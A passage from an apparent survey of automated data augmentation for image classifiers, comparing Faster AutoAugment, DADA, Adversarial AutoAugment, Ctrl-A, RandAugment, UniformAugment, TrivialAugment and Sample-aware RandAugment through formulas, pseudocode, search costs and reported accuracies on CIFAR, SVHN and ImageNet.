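*Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) applies the method to object detection. It uses Bayesian optimization to choose how to copy and paste small objects into training images.

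### Faster AutoAugment and DADA

Reinforcement learning and Bayesian optimization use only a policy's score, whereas a gradient would also show which way to change each setting. A search like AutoAugment's has no usable gradient because each operation is either chosen or not, and either applied or not. The output of some operations, such as Posterize, also jumps as their strength varies. *Faster AutoAugment* (Hataya, Zdenek and colleagues, 2019) and *DADA* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2020) replace all of these discrete steps with smooth approximations.

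Suppose a policy applies operation O with probability p. The resulting image is b·O(x) + (1 − b)·x, where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A random 0 or 1 has no useful derivative with respect to p, so both methods calculate b from a random number u between 0 and 1:

b = σ( [log(p/(1 − p)) + log(u/(1 − u))] / λ )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and λ is a constant, set to 0.05 in Faster AutoAugment. If p is 0.8, a draw of u = 0.25 gives b ≈ 0.997 and a draw of u = 0.15 gives b ≈ 0.001. b is above one half whenever u is above 0.2, which happens 80% of the time. b now varies smoothly with p, so a program can calculate whether a slightly higher p would have reduced the loss.

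Choosing the operation requires a similar trick. During its search, Faster AutoAugment applies every operation to the image and blends the results using weights that it gradually adjusts. After the search, it draws one operation at a time according to those weights. DADA instead keeps a score for each sub-policy, adds random noise to the scores, and applies only the sub-policy with the highest noisy score. It uses a smooth version of this choice only to calculate gradients.

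That mismatch biases DADA's gradients. Li and colleagues correct the bias with an estimator called RELAX, which uses a second small network to approximate the loss. The corrected search found a better policy on CIFAR-10.

Magnitudes are the hardest part. Both methods use a straight-through estimator, which runs the operation exactly but calculates the gradient as if every pixel value rose one for one with the magnitude:

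∂L/∂m ≈ Σ ∂L/∂x̂ᵢⱼ

where L is the loss, m is the magnitude and x̂ᵢⱼ is a pixel of the altered image. This is a crude approximation. Turning a picture brightens some pixels and darkens others, so the estimated gradient can easily point the wrong way. Hataya and colleagues use it only for operations with discrete magnitudes, such as Posterize and Solarize, and report that it works well. Li and colleagues use it for rotation too. *CADDA* (2021), which adapted these methods to recordings of brain activity, reports that the straight-through estimator alone did not tune magnitudes properly. It's possible that DADA's policies succeed despite poorly tuned magnitudes.

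The two methods also have different objectives. Hataya and colleagues keep density matching but train a second network, called a critic, to measure the distance between augmented and original images. The search reduces this distance, along with a classification loss that discourages changes of class. Li and colleagues return to AutoAugment's aim of good validation performance after training with the policy:

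minimize L_val(w*(d)) over d, where w*(d) = argmin_w E[L_train(w, d)]

Here d stands for the policy's settings and w for the network's weights. An exact solution would require a full training run for every d. DADA instead alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. For each policy update, it estimates how the validation loss would change after one more training step. One step is a very short horizon for judging a policy, since augmentation mainly affects the end of training, as Ho and colleagues point out.

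The Faster AutoAugment and DADA searches each last 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 had 2.6% error with Faster AutoAugment and 2.7% with DADA. However, Hataya and colleagues also got 2.7% with policies left at their random starting values. On ImageNet, DADA nearly matched AutoAugment, with 22.5% error for ResNet-50. Faster AutoAugment reduced error only from 24.1% to 23.5%, less than half of AutoAugment's gain. Hataya and colleagues call this a 1.0-point improvement in their text, but their table shows 0.6.

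Gradients that take little compute also make it practical to search on a full dataset, which should help if small proxy tasks are a serious problem. For a Wide-ResNet-40-2 on CIFAR-10, however, more images did little to help either DADA or Faster AutoAugment. Searching on all 50,000 images instead of 4,000 lowered DADA's error from 3.61% to 3.53%. With Faster AutoAugment, the error rose from 3.7% to 4.1%, and a policy with more sub-policies recovered most of that loss.

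### Opposite objectives, similar gains

*Adversarial AutoAugment* takes nearly the opposite approach to Fast AutoAugment. It trains a policy network alongside the main network, and the policy network earns its reward by making the training images harder. *LatentAugment* (2023) gives the loss as

L(θ, μ) = −E[ (1/K) Σ log P(y | o_k(x), θ) ]

where o₁ to o_K are K augmentations that the policy network has drawn for an image x with label y. Training adjusts the main network's weights θ to lower this loss and the policy network's weights μ to raise it. There is no separate search, and *Adversarial AutoAugment* reports about 12 times less computation than AutoAugment on ImageNet.

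If a policy distorted a horse until it was barely recognizable, Fast AutoAugment would reject the policy because the network could no longer classify the image, while Adversarial AutoAugment would favour it for the same reason. Both methods still improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Adversarial AutoAugment reached 1.36% error and Fast AutoAugment reached 1.7% at best, compared with 2.3% for the same network with Cutout alone.

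The objectives conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different networks. Fast AutoAugment tests policies on a fixed network that has never trained on them. In Adversarial AutoAugment, the main network keeps learning, so a distortion that is hard today may be easy in a few epochs, and the policy network then has to switch to others. Because the policy keeps changing, the main network sees a lot of variety.

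This variety may matter more than the difficulty. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) solved Adversarial AutoAugment's objective exactly by searching exhaustively for the hardest policies, and found that this harmed generalization. Gradually increasing the difficulty worked no better than a random policy. The paper suggests that Adversarial AutoAugment may succeed because its imperfect optimization leaves the policies partly random. The method's larger gain might also come from training on several altered copies of each image at once, which the 1/K in the formula reflects.

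Fast AutoAugment probably also depends on its search not optimizing the objective too fully, since a policy that barely changes the images scores well. Both methods choose from much the same operations, with limits on how far each can distort an image. Within those limits, most policies add variety and leave the object recognizable, so searching with either objective can improve accuracy even if the objective is a poor guide to the best policy. A gain in clean accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the theory behind a search method.

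### Search cost

The table gives the search times that each method's developers reported, and the resulting test errors for a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 search (GPU-hours) | ImageNet search (GPU-hours) | Processor | CIFAR-10 error (%) | ImageNet error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 5,000 | 15,000 | Tesla P100 | 2.68 | 22.4 |
| PBA | 5 | – | Titan XP | 2.58 | – |
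| Fast AutoAugment | 3.5 | 450 | Tesla V100 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| Faster AutoAugment | 0.23 | 2.3 | Tesla V100 | 2.6 | 23.5 |
| DADA | 0.1 | 1.3 | Titan XP | 2.7 | 22.5 |

The processors differ in speed, so small differences in this table don't reliably show which search used less computation. For example, PBA's 5 hours on a Titan XP could be less computation than Fast AutoAugment's 3.5 hours on the newer V100. But the thousandfold drop from AutoAugment is far too large to be due to hardware alone.

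These figures also come from searches on samples as small as AutoAugment's. Fast AutoAugment's direct search with PyramidNet on the full CIFAR-10 dataset took up to 780 GPU-hours. None of the figures include the time to train the final network, which Ho and colleagues put at several days for a large network on CIFAR-10. Once a search takes only five hours, speeding it up further reduces the total time very little, at least on a dataset this small.

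### Adjusting the policy during the final training

Online methods adjust the policy while the final network trains, as Adversarial AutoAugment does. An early example is OHL-Auto-Aug (2019), which Li and colleagues estimate takes 83 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10 and 625 on ImageNet. *Ctrl-A* lists two examples from 2025: AdaAugment, which trains a second network to set the magnitudes, and a method for cervical cell images, which adjusts each augmentation's probability according to performance on augmented validation images.

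*Ctrl-A* itself, from March 2026, borrows from control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats. The signal it controls is the ratio

κ = (loss on augmented training images) / (loss on unaltered validation images)

A low ratio is a sign of overfitting, because it means the network does much better on images it has trained on. The target is κ = 2, so the training images should be clearly harder than the validation images. This is a compromise between Fast AutoAugment, which tends to select easy images, and Adversarial AutoAugment, which tends to select hard ones.

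Every five epochs, the program compares κ with its target and updates a number ξ, which determines how much damage each operation may do:

ξ_new = ξ + (1 − ξ)(κ − 2)

Suppose ξ is 0.9 and κ is 1.5, so the augmentation is too weak. ξ then changes by 0.1 × (−0.5) = −0.05, to 0.85. The program applies each operation to 1,000 validation images at ten strengths and estimates the strength at which accuracy falls to 85% of its normal value. That strength becomes the operation's upper limit for the next five epochs. If an operation reduces accuracy by less than this even at full strength, the program draws high strengths more often. Each operation has its own limit, so one that quickly makes images unrecognizable stays weak.

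All this adds about 10% to training time compared with TrivialAugment, which draws one operation and its strength at random. The two methods perform similarly in the standard training setup for a Wide-ResNet-28-10. With the same operations available to both, *Ctrl-A* reports these accuracies, with 95% uncertainty ranges:

| Dataset and setup | TrivialAugment (%) | Ctrl-A (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 97.60 ± 0.07 | 97.53 ± 0.08 |
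| CIFAR-100, standard | 84.03 ± 0.22 | 84.39 ± 0.23 |
| SVHN, standard | 98.13 ± 0.05 | 98.33 ± 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, modified | 97.89 ± 0.18 | 98.20 ± 0.09 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.74 ± 0.24 | 70.55 ± 0.29 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 71.36 ± 0.25 | 72.14 ± 0.75 |

The modified setup trains for 500 epochs instead of 200 and leaves out Cutout, among other changes. One reason for these changes is that Cutout provides much of the regularization in the standard setup, which can hide differences between policies. Without Cutout, TrivialAugment's loss ratio fell from about 2 to 0.75 and its accuracy dropped, while Ctrl-A strengthened its other distortions and lost almost no accuracy. So feedback seems most useful when the rest of the training setup provides too little regularization.

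The gains are small, and some of the choices behind them favour Ctrl-A. Its target ratio and number of operations per image come from experiments that compared test accuracy on CIFAR-10, although the same settings also worked on the other datasets. The source of the validation images is unclear. The main text describes them as held out from the training set, but an appendix allows for samples from the test set. A check found no overfitting to these images, but it used a network with only 568 parameters.

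*Ctrl-A* reports only clean accuracy, on datasets of small images, and its developers lacked the hardware for full ImageNet. During training, the method measures accuracy on distorted images, but only to set the strength of those same distortions, so these measurements don't test robustness to an unfamiliar shift.

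## RandAugment, UniformAugment and TrivialAugment

The faster methods above still search a huge set of candidate policies. Cubuk and colleagues shrank the set for RandAugment (2019) until they could try a handful of settings and keep the best one. UniformAugment (2020) and TrivialAugment (2021) each use one fixed random policy and need no search.

### RandAugment

RandAugment has two settings: N, the number of operations per image, and M, a magnitude that all operations share.

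```
RandAugment(image, N, M):
    repeat N times:
        op = uniform random draw from 14 operations
        image = op(image, M)
    return image
```

RandAugment's 14 operations are AutoAugment's 16 without Invert, Cutout and Sample Pairing, plus Identity, which leaves the image unchanged. RandAugment has no probabilities to set, and each draw has a 1 in 14 chance of picking Identity. The same operation can be drawn twice for one image.

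PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, sets N = 2 and M = 9 by default (*Source code for torchvision.transforms.autoaugment*). Suppose that RandAugment, with these settings, draws Rotate and then Brightness for the same CIFAR-10 horse. On PyTorch's scale, magnitude 9 means a rotation of 9 degrees, and a coin flip sets the direction. For Brightness, it means a change of 27%. If the coin flip picks "darker", a red value of 201 drops to about 147. The operations will probably be different in the next epoch, but M is still 9, so every rotation in this training run is 9 degrees in one direction or the other.

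RandAugment uses one magnitude for all operations, even though 9 on the rotation scale has no natural connection with 9 on the brightness scale. Cubuk and colleagues got the idea from Population Based Augmentation, where the magnitudes of different operations rose in a similar way during training. They tested it by changing the magnitude of one operation while keeping the rest fixed. Trying twenty magnitudes improved accuracy by at most 0.19 percentage points for Rotate and 0.07 for TranslateX. Picking the best of twenty noisy results exaggerates the gain, so sharing a magnitude probably reduces accuracy by less than this, at least for these two operations.

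RandAugment compared a constant magnitude with one drawn at random between two limits. On CIFAR-10, the random magnitude gave 97.3% validation accuracy and the constant gave 97.2%. RandAugment kept the constant because it requires tuning one number instead of two.

### UniformAugment

LingChen, Khonsari and colleagues (2020), in *UniformAugment*, fixed the number of operations at two and left everything else to chance.

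```
UniformAugment(image):
    repeat 2 times:
        op = uniform random draw from 15 operations
        p  = uniform random draw between 0 and 1
        m  = uniform random draw between 0 and 1
        with probability p: image = op(image, m)
    return image
```

The 15 operations are AutoAugment's without Sample Pairing. The program draws a new p every time, so it applies an operation with probability 0.5, the average of p. This is why other descriptions of UniformAugment say that it drops each operation with probability 0.5. A quarter of the images get both operations, half get one, and a quarter get none.

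Suppose the program draws ShearX for the horse, with p = 0.7 and m = 0.6, and applies it. The range for ShearX runs from −0.3 to 0.3, so 0.6 of the way along it is a shear of 0.06, which shifts the top of the picture by about two pixels relative to the bottom. The program then draws Posterize with p = 0.2 and skips it, so the horse comes out slightly slanted but otherwise unchanged.

LingChen and colleagues justify uniform sampling with an assumption they call approximate invariance: most altered images still represent their class and could plausibly have come from the original distribution. Training then minimizes the average loss over all available transformations t,

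(1/n) Σᵢ ∫ ℓ( f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) dU(t)

where n is the number of training images, ℓ is the loss, f is the network and U is the uniform distribution over transformations. They rely on an earlier theoretical result that this averaging reduces the variance of the loss and its gradient, so training depends less on which images happened to be in the dataset.

The argument supports sampling randomly from a good set of transformations, but it doesn't show that uniform sampling is best, because averaging over some other distribution would also reduce variance. It also doesn't show how to find a good set. LingChen and colleagues consider this more important than searching for the best settings within a given set, and leave it to future work.

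### TrivialAugment

TrivialAugment is simpler still. Müller and Hutter (2021), in *TrivialAugment*, apply one operation to each image.

```
TrivialAugment(image):
    op = uniform random draw from 14 operations
    m  = uniform random draw from 0, 1, 2, ..., 30
    return op(image, m)
```

Suppose TrivialAugment draws Rotate with m = 20 for an image of a horse. With the "wide" ranges in PyTorch's version, m = 30 rotates an image by 135 degrees, so m = 20 rotates the horse by 90 degrees. If TrivialAugment draws Color with m = 3 in the next epoch, the saturation changes by about 10% and the image looks almost the same as the original.

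TrivialAugment is not a special case of RandAugment, because it draws a new magnitude for each image. RandAugment with N = 1 also applies one random operation, but it uses the same M for every image in the training run. Setting M to 15 would match TrivialAugment's average magnitude but give every image a medium distortion. No value of M can reproduce TrivialAugment's mixture, in which some images are distorted very strongly and others hardly at all. The random-magnitude version of RandAugment that Cubuk and colleagues set aside would be nearly the same algorithm as TrivialAugment if N were 1 and its magnitude limits were the two ends of the scale. It would then have no limits to tune.

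Müller and Hutter tested how much mixing weak and strong distortions matters by restricting the magnitudes available to TrivialAugment, using RandAugment's ranges and a Wide-ResNet-28-10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 82.98% when every operation ran at magnitude 30, 83.46% with a random choice between 0 and 30, and 83.54% with all 31 magnitudes. Mixing therefore seems to help on CIFAR-100, while the magnitudes in between add little. Mixing made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, and on SVHN full strength was slightly better than the mixture (98.16% compared with 98.05%).

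Some training programs compromise by adding a small random spread to RandAugment's M. *Sample-aware RandAugment* notes that the original implementations of several newer networks, including the vision transformers DeiT and Swin, do this.

### From 10³² policies to one

The number of candidate policies falls sharply from AutoAugment to TrivialAugment:

| Method | Candidate policies | Operations per image | Magnitude | Unaltered images |
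|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | about 10³² | 0 to 2 | searched for each operation in each sub-policy | depends on the policy |
| RandAugment | about 10² | N | one tuned value | 0.5% if N = 2 |
| UniformAugment | 1 | 0 to 2 | new draw for each operation | 25% |
| TrivialAugment | 1 | 1 | new draw for each image | about 10% |

RandAugment's figure is 3 × 30 = 90 because N can be 1, 2 or 3 and M can be any whole number from 1 to 30. LingChen and colleagues give UniformAugment's search space as 0 because there is nothing to search, but a fixed policy counts as one option. The last column leaves out flips, crops and the separate Cutout step, which usually change the image anyway. For TrivialAugment, it includes Identity and draws whose magnitude is too low to have any effect.

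The table counts the policies someone could choose from, which is different from the variety of images one policy produces. Removing the search did not make the training images less varied. AutoAugment's final policy has 25 sub-policies with at most four outcomes each, or at most 100 in total, ignoring random directions. RandAugment with N = 2 has 14 × 14 = 196 ordered pairs of operations. TrivialAugment has eleven operations with 31 magnitudes each and three without a magnitude, for 344 combinations.

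### What people still choose by hand

TrivialAugment, which Müller and Hutter call parameter-free, gives the user no numbers to tune, but someone still had to choose its operations and the maximum distortion for each magnitude scale. These choices reflect prior knowledge about images, most of it inherited from AutoAugment. The table compares some of the ranges, with translations given for 32-pixel images.

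| Operation | RandAugment | UniformAugment | TrivialAugment, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | up to 30° | up to 30° | up to 135° |
| ShearX, ShearY | up to 0.3 | up to 0.3 | up to 0.99 |
| TranslateX, TranslateY | up to 10 pixels | up to 14 pixels | up to 32 pixels |
| Posterize | keeps 4 to 8 binary digits | keeps 4 to 8 | keeps 2 to 8 |
| Brightness, Color, Contrast, Sharpness | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.01 to 2 |
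| Invert | not included | included | not included |
| Cutout | not included | included | not included |

The wide ranges allow distortions that don't preserve the label. A 32-pixel shift moves a CIFAR-10 picture completely out of the frame, and TrivialAugment turns about one training image in 220 into a blank square that keeps its original label. Shifts remove at least half of the picture in about 7% of images, and rotations exceed 90 degrees in about 2%.

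Networks still train well on these images, which weakens the case for approximate invariance. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* takes UniformAugment's good accuracy as evidence for this assumption. But TrivialAugment reaches similar accuracy with ranges that clearly violate it for some images, so good accuracy is weak evidence that it holds. Training probably works well as long as most images remain recognizable.

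The ranges do affect accuracy. LingChen and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 using UniformAugment with three sets of ranges, and found 2.77% error with narrow ranges, 2.67% with the default and 2.99% with wide ones. The difference between narrow and default is small enough to be chance, but the wide ranges seem to have hurt. With the same type of network, Müller and Hutter found 97.46% accuracy (2.54% error) for TrivialAugment with both its standard and its wide ranges. Wide ranges may have hurt only UniformAugment because it can apply two extreme distortions to the same image, or because its wide ranges included larger Cutout squares.

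On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment's wide ranges raised the accuracy of the same network from 83.54% to 84.33%. On CIFAR-10, they lowered the accuracy of the much smaller Wide-ResNet-40-2 from 96.62% to 96.32%. In instructions reproduced on ecosyste.ms, the developers recommend the standard ranges for setups that need very little compute, such as this smaller network, and the wide ranges for everything else. A user who follows this advice adjusts augmentation strength to network size, as tuning M does in RandAugment, but with two options instead of thirty.

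The list of operations matters less, as long as it's sensible. Müller and Hutter tried TrivialAugment with lists from several earlier methods and got CIFAR-10 accuracies between 97.42% and 97.47%. Accuracy fell to 97.24% with a longer list that added a blur, a smoothing filter and horizontal and vertical flips. The same list reduced accuracy on SVHN from about 98.05% to 97.63%, which is unsurprising because SVHN contains house numbers and flips distort digits. They also removed operations at random from RandAugment's list and found that ten of the 14 gave nearly the same accuracy.

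Cubuk and colleagues measured how much each operation contributed to RandAugment by adding it to random subsets of the others. Rotate helped most, raising CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.3 points on average, and each of the two shears added 0.9. Posterize lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. These networks trained without flips, crops or Cutout, so geometric operations could help more than they normally would.

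*Sample-aware RandAugment* reports a similar test with the usual flips, crops and Cutout, in which each run leaves out one operation. On CIFAR-10, leaving out Posterize lowered accuracy the most, by 0.16 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell by 0.53 points without TranslateY and by 0.01 without TranslateX. It's hard to see why vertical shifts should matter so much more than horizontal ones, and with three runs per setting, some of these differences are probably noise. Neither experiment is a good basis for deciding whether to keep Posterize.

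Both lists come from work on photographs and house numbers, and some of their assumptions fail for other kinds of images. On an immunohistochemistry slide, for example, the Color operation at its lowest setting removes almost all of the brown dye color that the diagnosis can depend on. TrivialAugment has no setting that would prompt a user to consider this. Müller and Hutter also found that TrivialAugment needs tuning for object detection, and they recommend it without reservation only for image classification.

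### The same magnitude on different scales

A published value of M is ambiguous because its meaning depends on the scale. Cubuk and colleagues define 10 as the maximum, where Rotate turns an image by 30 degrees, but they also test higher values. Their best value for the EfficientNet-B5 network was 17, which would mean 51 degrees if the scale continues linearly. PyTorch spreads the same 30 degrees over 31 levels, from 0 to 30.

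The best setting that Cubuk and colleagues found for ResNet-50 on ImageNet was N = 2 and M = 9. PyTorch uses the same numbers by default, but its M = 9 rotates an image by 9 degrees instead of the paper's 27. PyTorch also can't reach the rotation that suited EfficientNet-B5 unless the user changes its ranges.

If the factors for the colour operations Brightness, Color, Contrast and Sharpness run evenly from 0.1 to 1.9 as M goes from 0 to 10, then M = 5 gives exactly 1, which leaves the image unchanged. The best magnitude for the Wide-ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 was 5, so on this literal reading of the scale, four of the 14 operations did nothing in that policy. PyTorch avoids this by using M to set the distance from 1 and choosing the direction at random, so a higher M always means a stronger change.

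PyTorch also scales RandAugment's translations with image size but limits TrivialAugment's to 32 pixels. On a 224-pixel ImageNet image, TrivialAugment's "wide" policy therefore shifts the image by at most 14% of its width, while RandAugment at full magnitude shifts it by 45%.

### The cost of tuning N and M

RandAugment needs no proxy task. For each setting, Cubuk and colleagues trained the full network on most of the training set and measured its accuracy on the held-out images, then kept the best setting. Testing each setting therefore takes about as much compute as the final training run.

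Müller and Hutter estimate that the search adds the equivalent of 4 to 80 training runs for RandAugment, 40 to 800 for AutoAugment, one for Fast AutoAugment and none for TrivialAugment. RandAugment's lower figure corresponds to the five settings that Cubuk and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. Training with each setting on 90% of the images is equivalent to 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 full runs. The upper figure fits a search over all 90 combinations, since 90 × 0.9 = 81. Müller and Hutter ran such a search for one small network, and it took 91 trainings including the final one.

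Their estimates of training time on an RTX 2080 Ti processor give these totals in GPU-hours for CIFAR:

| Network | One training run | RandAugment, 5 settings | RandAugment, 90 settings | AutoAugment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-40-2 | 2.2 | 10 | 180 | 1,600 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 5.6 | 25 | 455 | 1,600 |
| Shake-Shake | 41.5 | 187 | 3,360 | 1,600 |

The 1,600 hours are lower than the 5,000 that AutoAugment's developers reported, partly because the processor is different. AutoAugment's search takes the same time whichever network uses the policy, but RandAugment's takes longer for larger networks. For the Shake-Shake network, a full grid search over RandAugment's only 90 policies would take about twice as long as AutoAugment's search. RandAugment's search is fast only if someone can guess in advance which few settings are worth trying.

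Cubuk and colleagues made such guesses separately for each dataset. On CIFAR-10 they fixed N at 3 and tried five magnitudes from 4 to 11. On CIFAR-100 they tried N = 1 and 2 with magnitudes of 2, 6, 10 and 14, and on SVHN they tried four magnitudes with N = 3. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they tried three values of N and six of M, which allow up to 18 combinations, well above the 4.5 runs in the lower estimate. Müller and Hutter point out that choosing a suitable grid can be hard on an unfamiliar task.

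Many users could skip the search and use RandAugment's default. The remaining disadvantage is that its single magnitude may not suit their network or dataset.

### Adjusting the magnitude to each image

*Sample-aware RandAugment*, from August 2025, keeps RandAugment's 14 operations and chooses them at random, but for half of the images it sets the magnitude according to how easily the network recognizes the picture. Easy images get strong distortions and hard ones get weak distortions. The program loads a batch of twice the usual size, splits it at random into two halves, and proceeds as follows:

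```
for each image in the first half:
    apply 2 random operations, each at a random magnitude
update the network on the first half
for each image in the second half:
    score = how well the network recognizes the unaltered image
    apply 2 random operations, both at magnitude = score
update the network on the second half
```

The score compares the network's predicted probabilities with the correct label. If p_k is the predicted probability of class k, y is the correct class and c is the number of classes, then

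score = ( p_y / √(Σ p_k²) )^γ, with γ = ε / log c

The part in brackets is the cosine similarity between the prediction and the label, which is 1 when the network is certain of the right answer and close to 0 when it is confidently wrong. The exponent γ compensates for the number of classes. A network that gives every class the same probability has a cosine similarity of 1/√c, or about 0.03 with 1,000 classes. The exponent makes its score e^(−ε/2) for any number of classes, which is about 0.37 at the usual setting of ε = 2.

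Suppose the network gives the horse picture probabilities of 0.6 for "horse", 0.3 for "deer" and 0.1 for "dog". The cosine similarity is 0.88 and the score is 0.90. If a score of 1 means a turn of 30 degrees, Rotate would turn this picture by 27 degrees. If the probabilities were instead 0.2 for "horse", 0.7 for "deer" and 0.1 for "dog", the score would be 0.32 and the turn about 10 degrees.

There is no separate search, but scoring requires an extra pass through the network for half of the images. An epoch took 105 seconds instead of 96 on CIFAR-100 and 591 instead of 540 on ImageNet, so both rose by about 9%. *Sample-aware RandAugment* reports these clean accuracies, in percent:

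| Dataset and network | Sample-aware RandAugment | TrivialAugment, wide | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 97.67 | 97.46 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Shake-Shake | 98.36 | 98.21 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 84.64 | 84.33 | 83.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Shake-Shake | 85.74 | 86.19 | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 78.31 | 78.07 | 78.06 |
| Food101, ResNet-50 | 87.04 | – | 85.97 |
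| ImageNet-LT, ResNet-50 | 46.76 | – | 45.18 |

Among comparisons with matching training setups, the gains over RandAugment are largest on Food101, a set of photographs of dishes, and ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. RandAugment used the setting found on ImageNet, though, and might have done better with tuning.

Most of the other figures for TrivialAugment and RandAugment come from their own papers, and differences in setup can affect accuracy more than the augmentation method does. The Sample-aware RandAugment paper reports 78.06% on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 trained with RandAugment in its own setup, compared with 77.6% in the original RandAugment paper. That difference of almost half a point is larger than the quarter of a point that Sample-aware RandAugment added.

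The developers' experiments also suggest that most of the benefit on CIFAR-100 comes from distorting half of the images more strongly, rather than from adjusting the magnitude to each image. Accuracy was 84.64% with the full method and 83.93% when both halves of the batch received random magnitudes. In another experiment they set ε to 0, which makes the exponent 0 and the score 1 for every image. The second half of the batch then received the maximum magnitude regardless of difficulty, and accuracy was still 84.44%. Stronger distortion therefore seems to account for about 0.5 of the 0.7 points, though each figure averages only three runs.

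## Whether searched policies beat random ones, and why the gap is small

On ordinary test images, the best searched and random policies usually give accuracies within a few tenths of a percentage point of each other, and neither kind is consistently better. The strongest result in favour of search is also the oldest, from the AutoAugment paper.

### AutoAugment with random settings

Cubuk and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet-28-10 with randomized versions of their CIFAR-10 policy. They first kept the policy's operations but gave each one a random probability and magnitude, then randomized the operations as well. They tried 20 random policies at each stage and kept each policy fixed throughout training.

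| Augmentation | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Flips and crops | 3.9 |
| Flips, crops and Cutout | 3.1 |
| Policy with everything randomized | 3.1 |
| Policy with random probabilities and magnitudes | 3.0 |
| Searched policy | 2.6 |

Whether the random policies helped at all depends on the baseline. Cubuk and colleagues write that they used the same procedure here as in their main experiments, which included Cutout. They don't say again that they used Cutout, but the natural reading is that they did, which makes 3.1% error the fair baseline. If so, a fully random policy added nothing to flips, crops and Cutout, and the whole gain came from the search. Their conclusion that even random policies bring "appreciable improvements" holds only against the 3.9% error without Cutout.

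The random policies' error rates had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. That is about the same as the uncertainty in the searched policy's score, so much of the spread could be ordinary variation between training runs. Even the best random policy had 3.0% error when averaged over five runs. Picking the best of 20 random policies therefore lowered error by about 0.1 points, while the search over 15,000 policies lowered it by about 0.5. The searched policy's 2.6% error may be slightly too low, though. AutoAugment's error on this network is also reported as 2.68%, and Müller and Hutter got 2.69% when they reran the published policy.

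### Random once or random for every image

RandAugment reached 2.7% error, compared with 3.1% for random policies in AutoAugment's test with the same type of network. That test picked each random policy once, before training, so the network kept seeing the same few sub-policies, whereas RandAugment draws new operations for every image. With N = 3, its setting for CIFAR-10, there are 14³ = 2,744 possible sequences. RandAugment's developers also tuned its magnitude, choosing the best of five values.

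UniformAugment helps separate the effect of redrawing the policy for every image from the effect of tuning the magnitude, because it has nothing to tune. It applies two operations with random probabilities and magnitudes, much like the random policies in AutoAugment's test, but redraws them for every image. Its reported error is 2.67%, so redrawing seems to matter more than tuning the magnitude.

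This comparison isn't controlled. UniformAugment leaves out Sample Pairing, which AutoAugment's random policies could include, but that probably matters little, since TrivialAugment reached 2.53% error with AutoAugment's full list of operations. Differences in training setup are harder to rule out. In AutoAugment's experiments, accuracy stopped improving at about 20 sub-policies, which suggests that thousands of sequences shouldn't help much, but Fast AutoAugment's accuracy kept improving up to 100 or more. Fresh draws probably explain part of the 0.4-point difference, and the training setup may explain the rest.

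### RandAugment against AutoAugment

Cubuk and colleagues compared the two methods directly in the RandAugment paper. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs for CIFAR and SVHN. "SVHN core" means the 73,000 main training images, without the easier extra ones.

| Dataset and network | Standard augmentation | AutoAugment | RandAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 94.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
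| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.1 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PyramidNet | 97.3 | 98.5 | 98.5 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| SVHN core, Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B5 | 83.2 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 |

AutoAugment's lead of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 is ten test images out of 10,000. RandAugment's lead of 0.6 points on the two EfficientNets is larger, but its developers took AutoAugment's ImageNet scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning it, so differences in training could explain part of the gap. They also mention only the standard training and validation images for these runs. If they used the validation images both to choose M and to report the score, that would favour RandAugment slightly.

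RandAugment tied with AutoAugment on ResNet-50 despite training for 180 epochs rather than 270. *Sample-aware RandAugment* reran RandAugment for 270 epochs and got 78.06%, almost half a point above AutoAugment. On the larger ResNet-200, the rerun reached 80.43%, between AutoAugment's 80.0% and Fast AutoAugment's 80.6%. The searched policies' figures again come from their own papers.

These comparisons are between a very large search and a very small one, because RandAugment still requires tuning N and M. UniformAugment and TrivialAugment use no search, so comparisons with them show more clearly how much search helps.

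### Reruns in one codebase

Müller and Hutter reran four earlier methods in the same code as TrivialAugment, so that differences in training wouldn't distort the comparison. For AutoAugment, Fast AutoAugment and RandAugment, they used the published policies instead of searching again. The table shows average accuracy in percent with 95% confidence intervals. WRN stands for Wide-ResNet, and the SVHN network is also a WRN-28-10.

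| Policy | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-40-2 | SVHN core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default augmentation | 97.03 ± 0.07 | 82.22 ± 0.25 | 78.42 ± 0.31 | 97.12 ± 0.05 |
| AutoAugment | 97.31 ± 0.22 | 82.91 ± 0.41 | 79.66 ± 0.17 | 97.99 ± 0.06 |
| Fast AutoAugment | 97.43 ± 0.09 | 83.27 ± 0.13 | 79.79 ± 0.21 | – |
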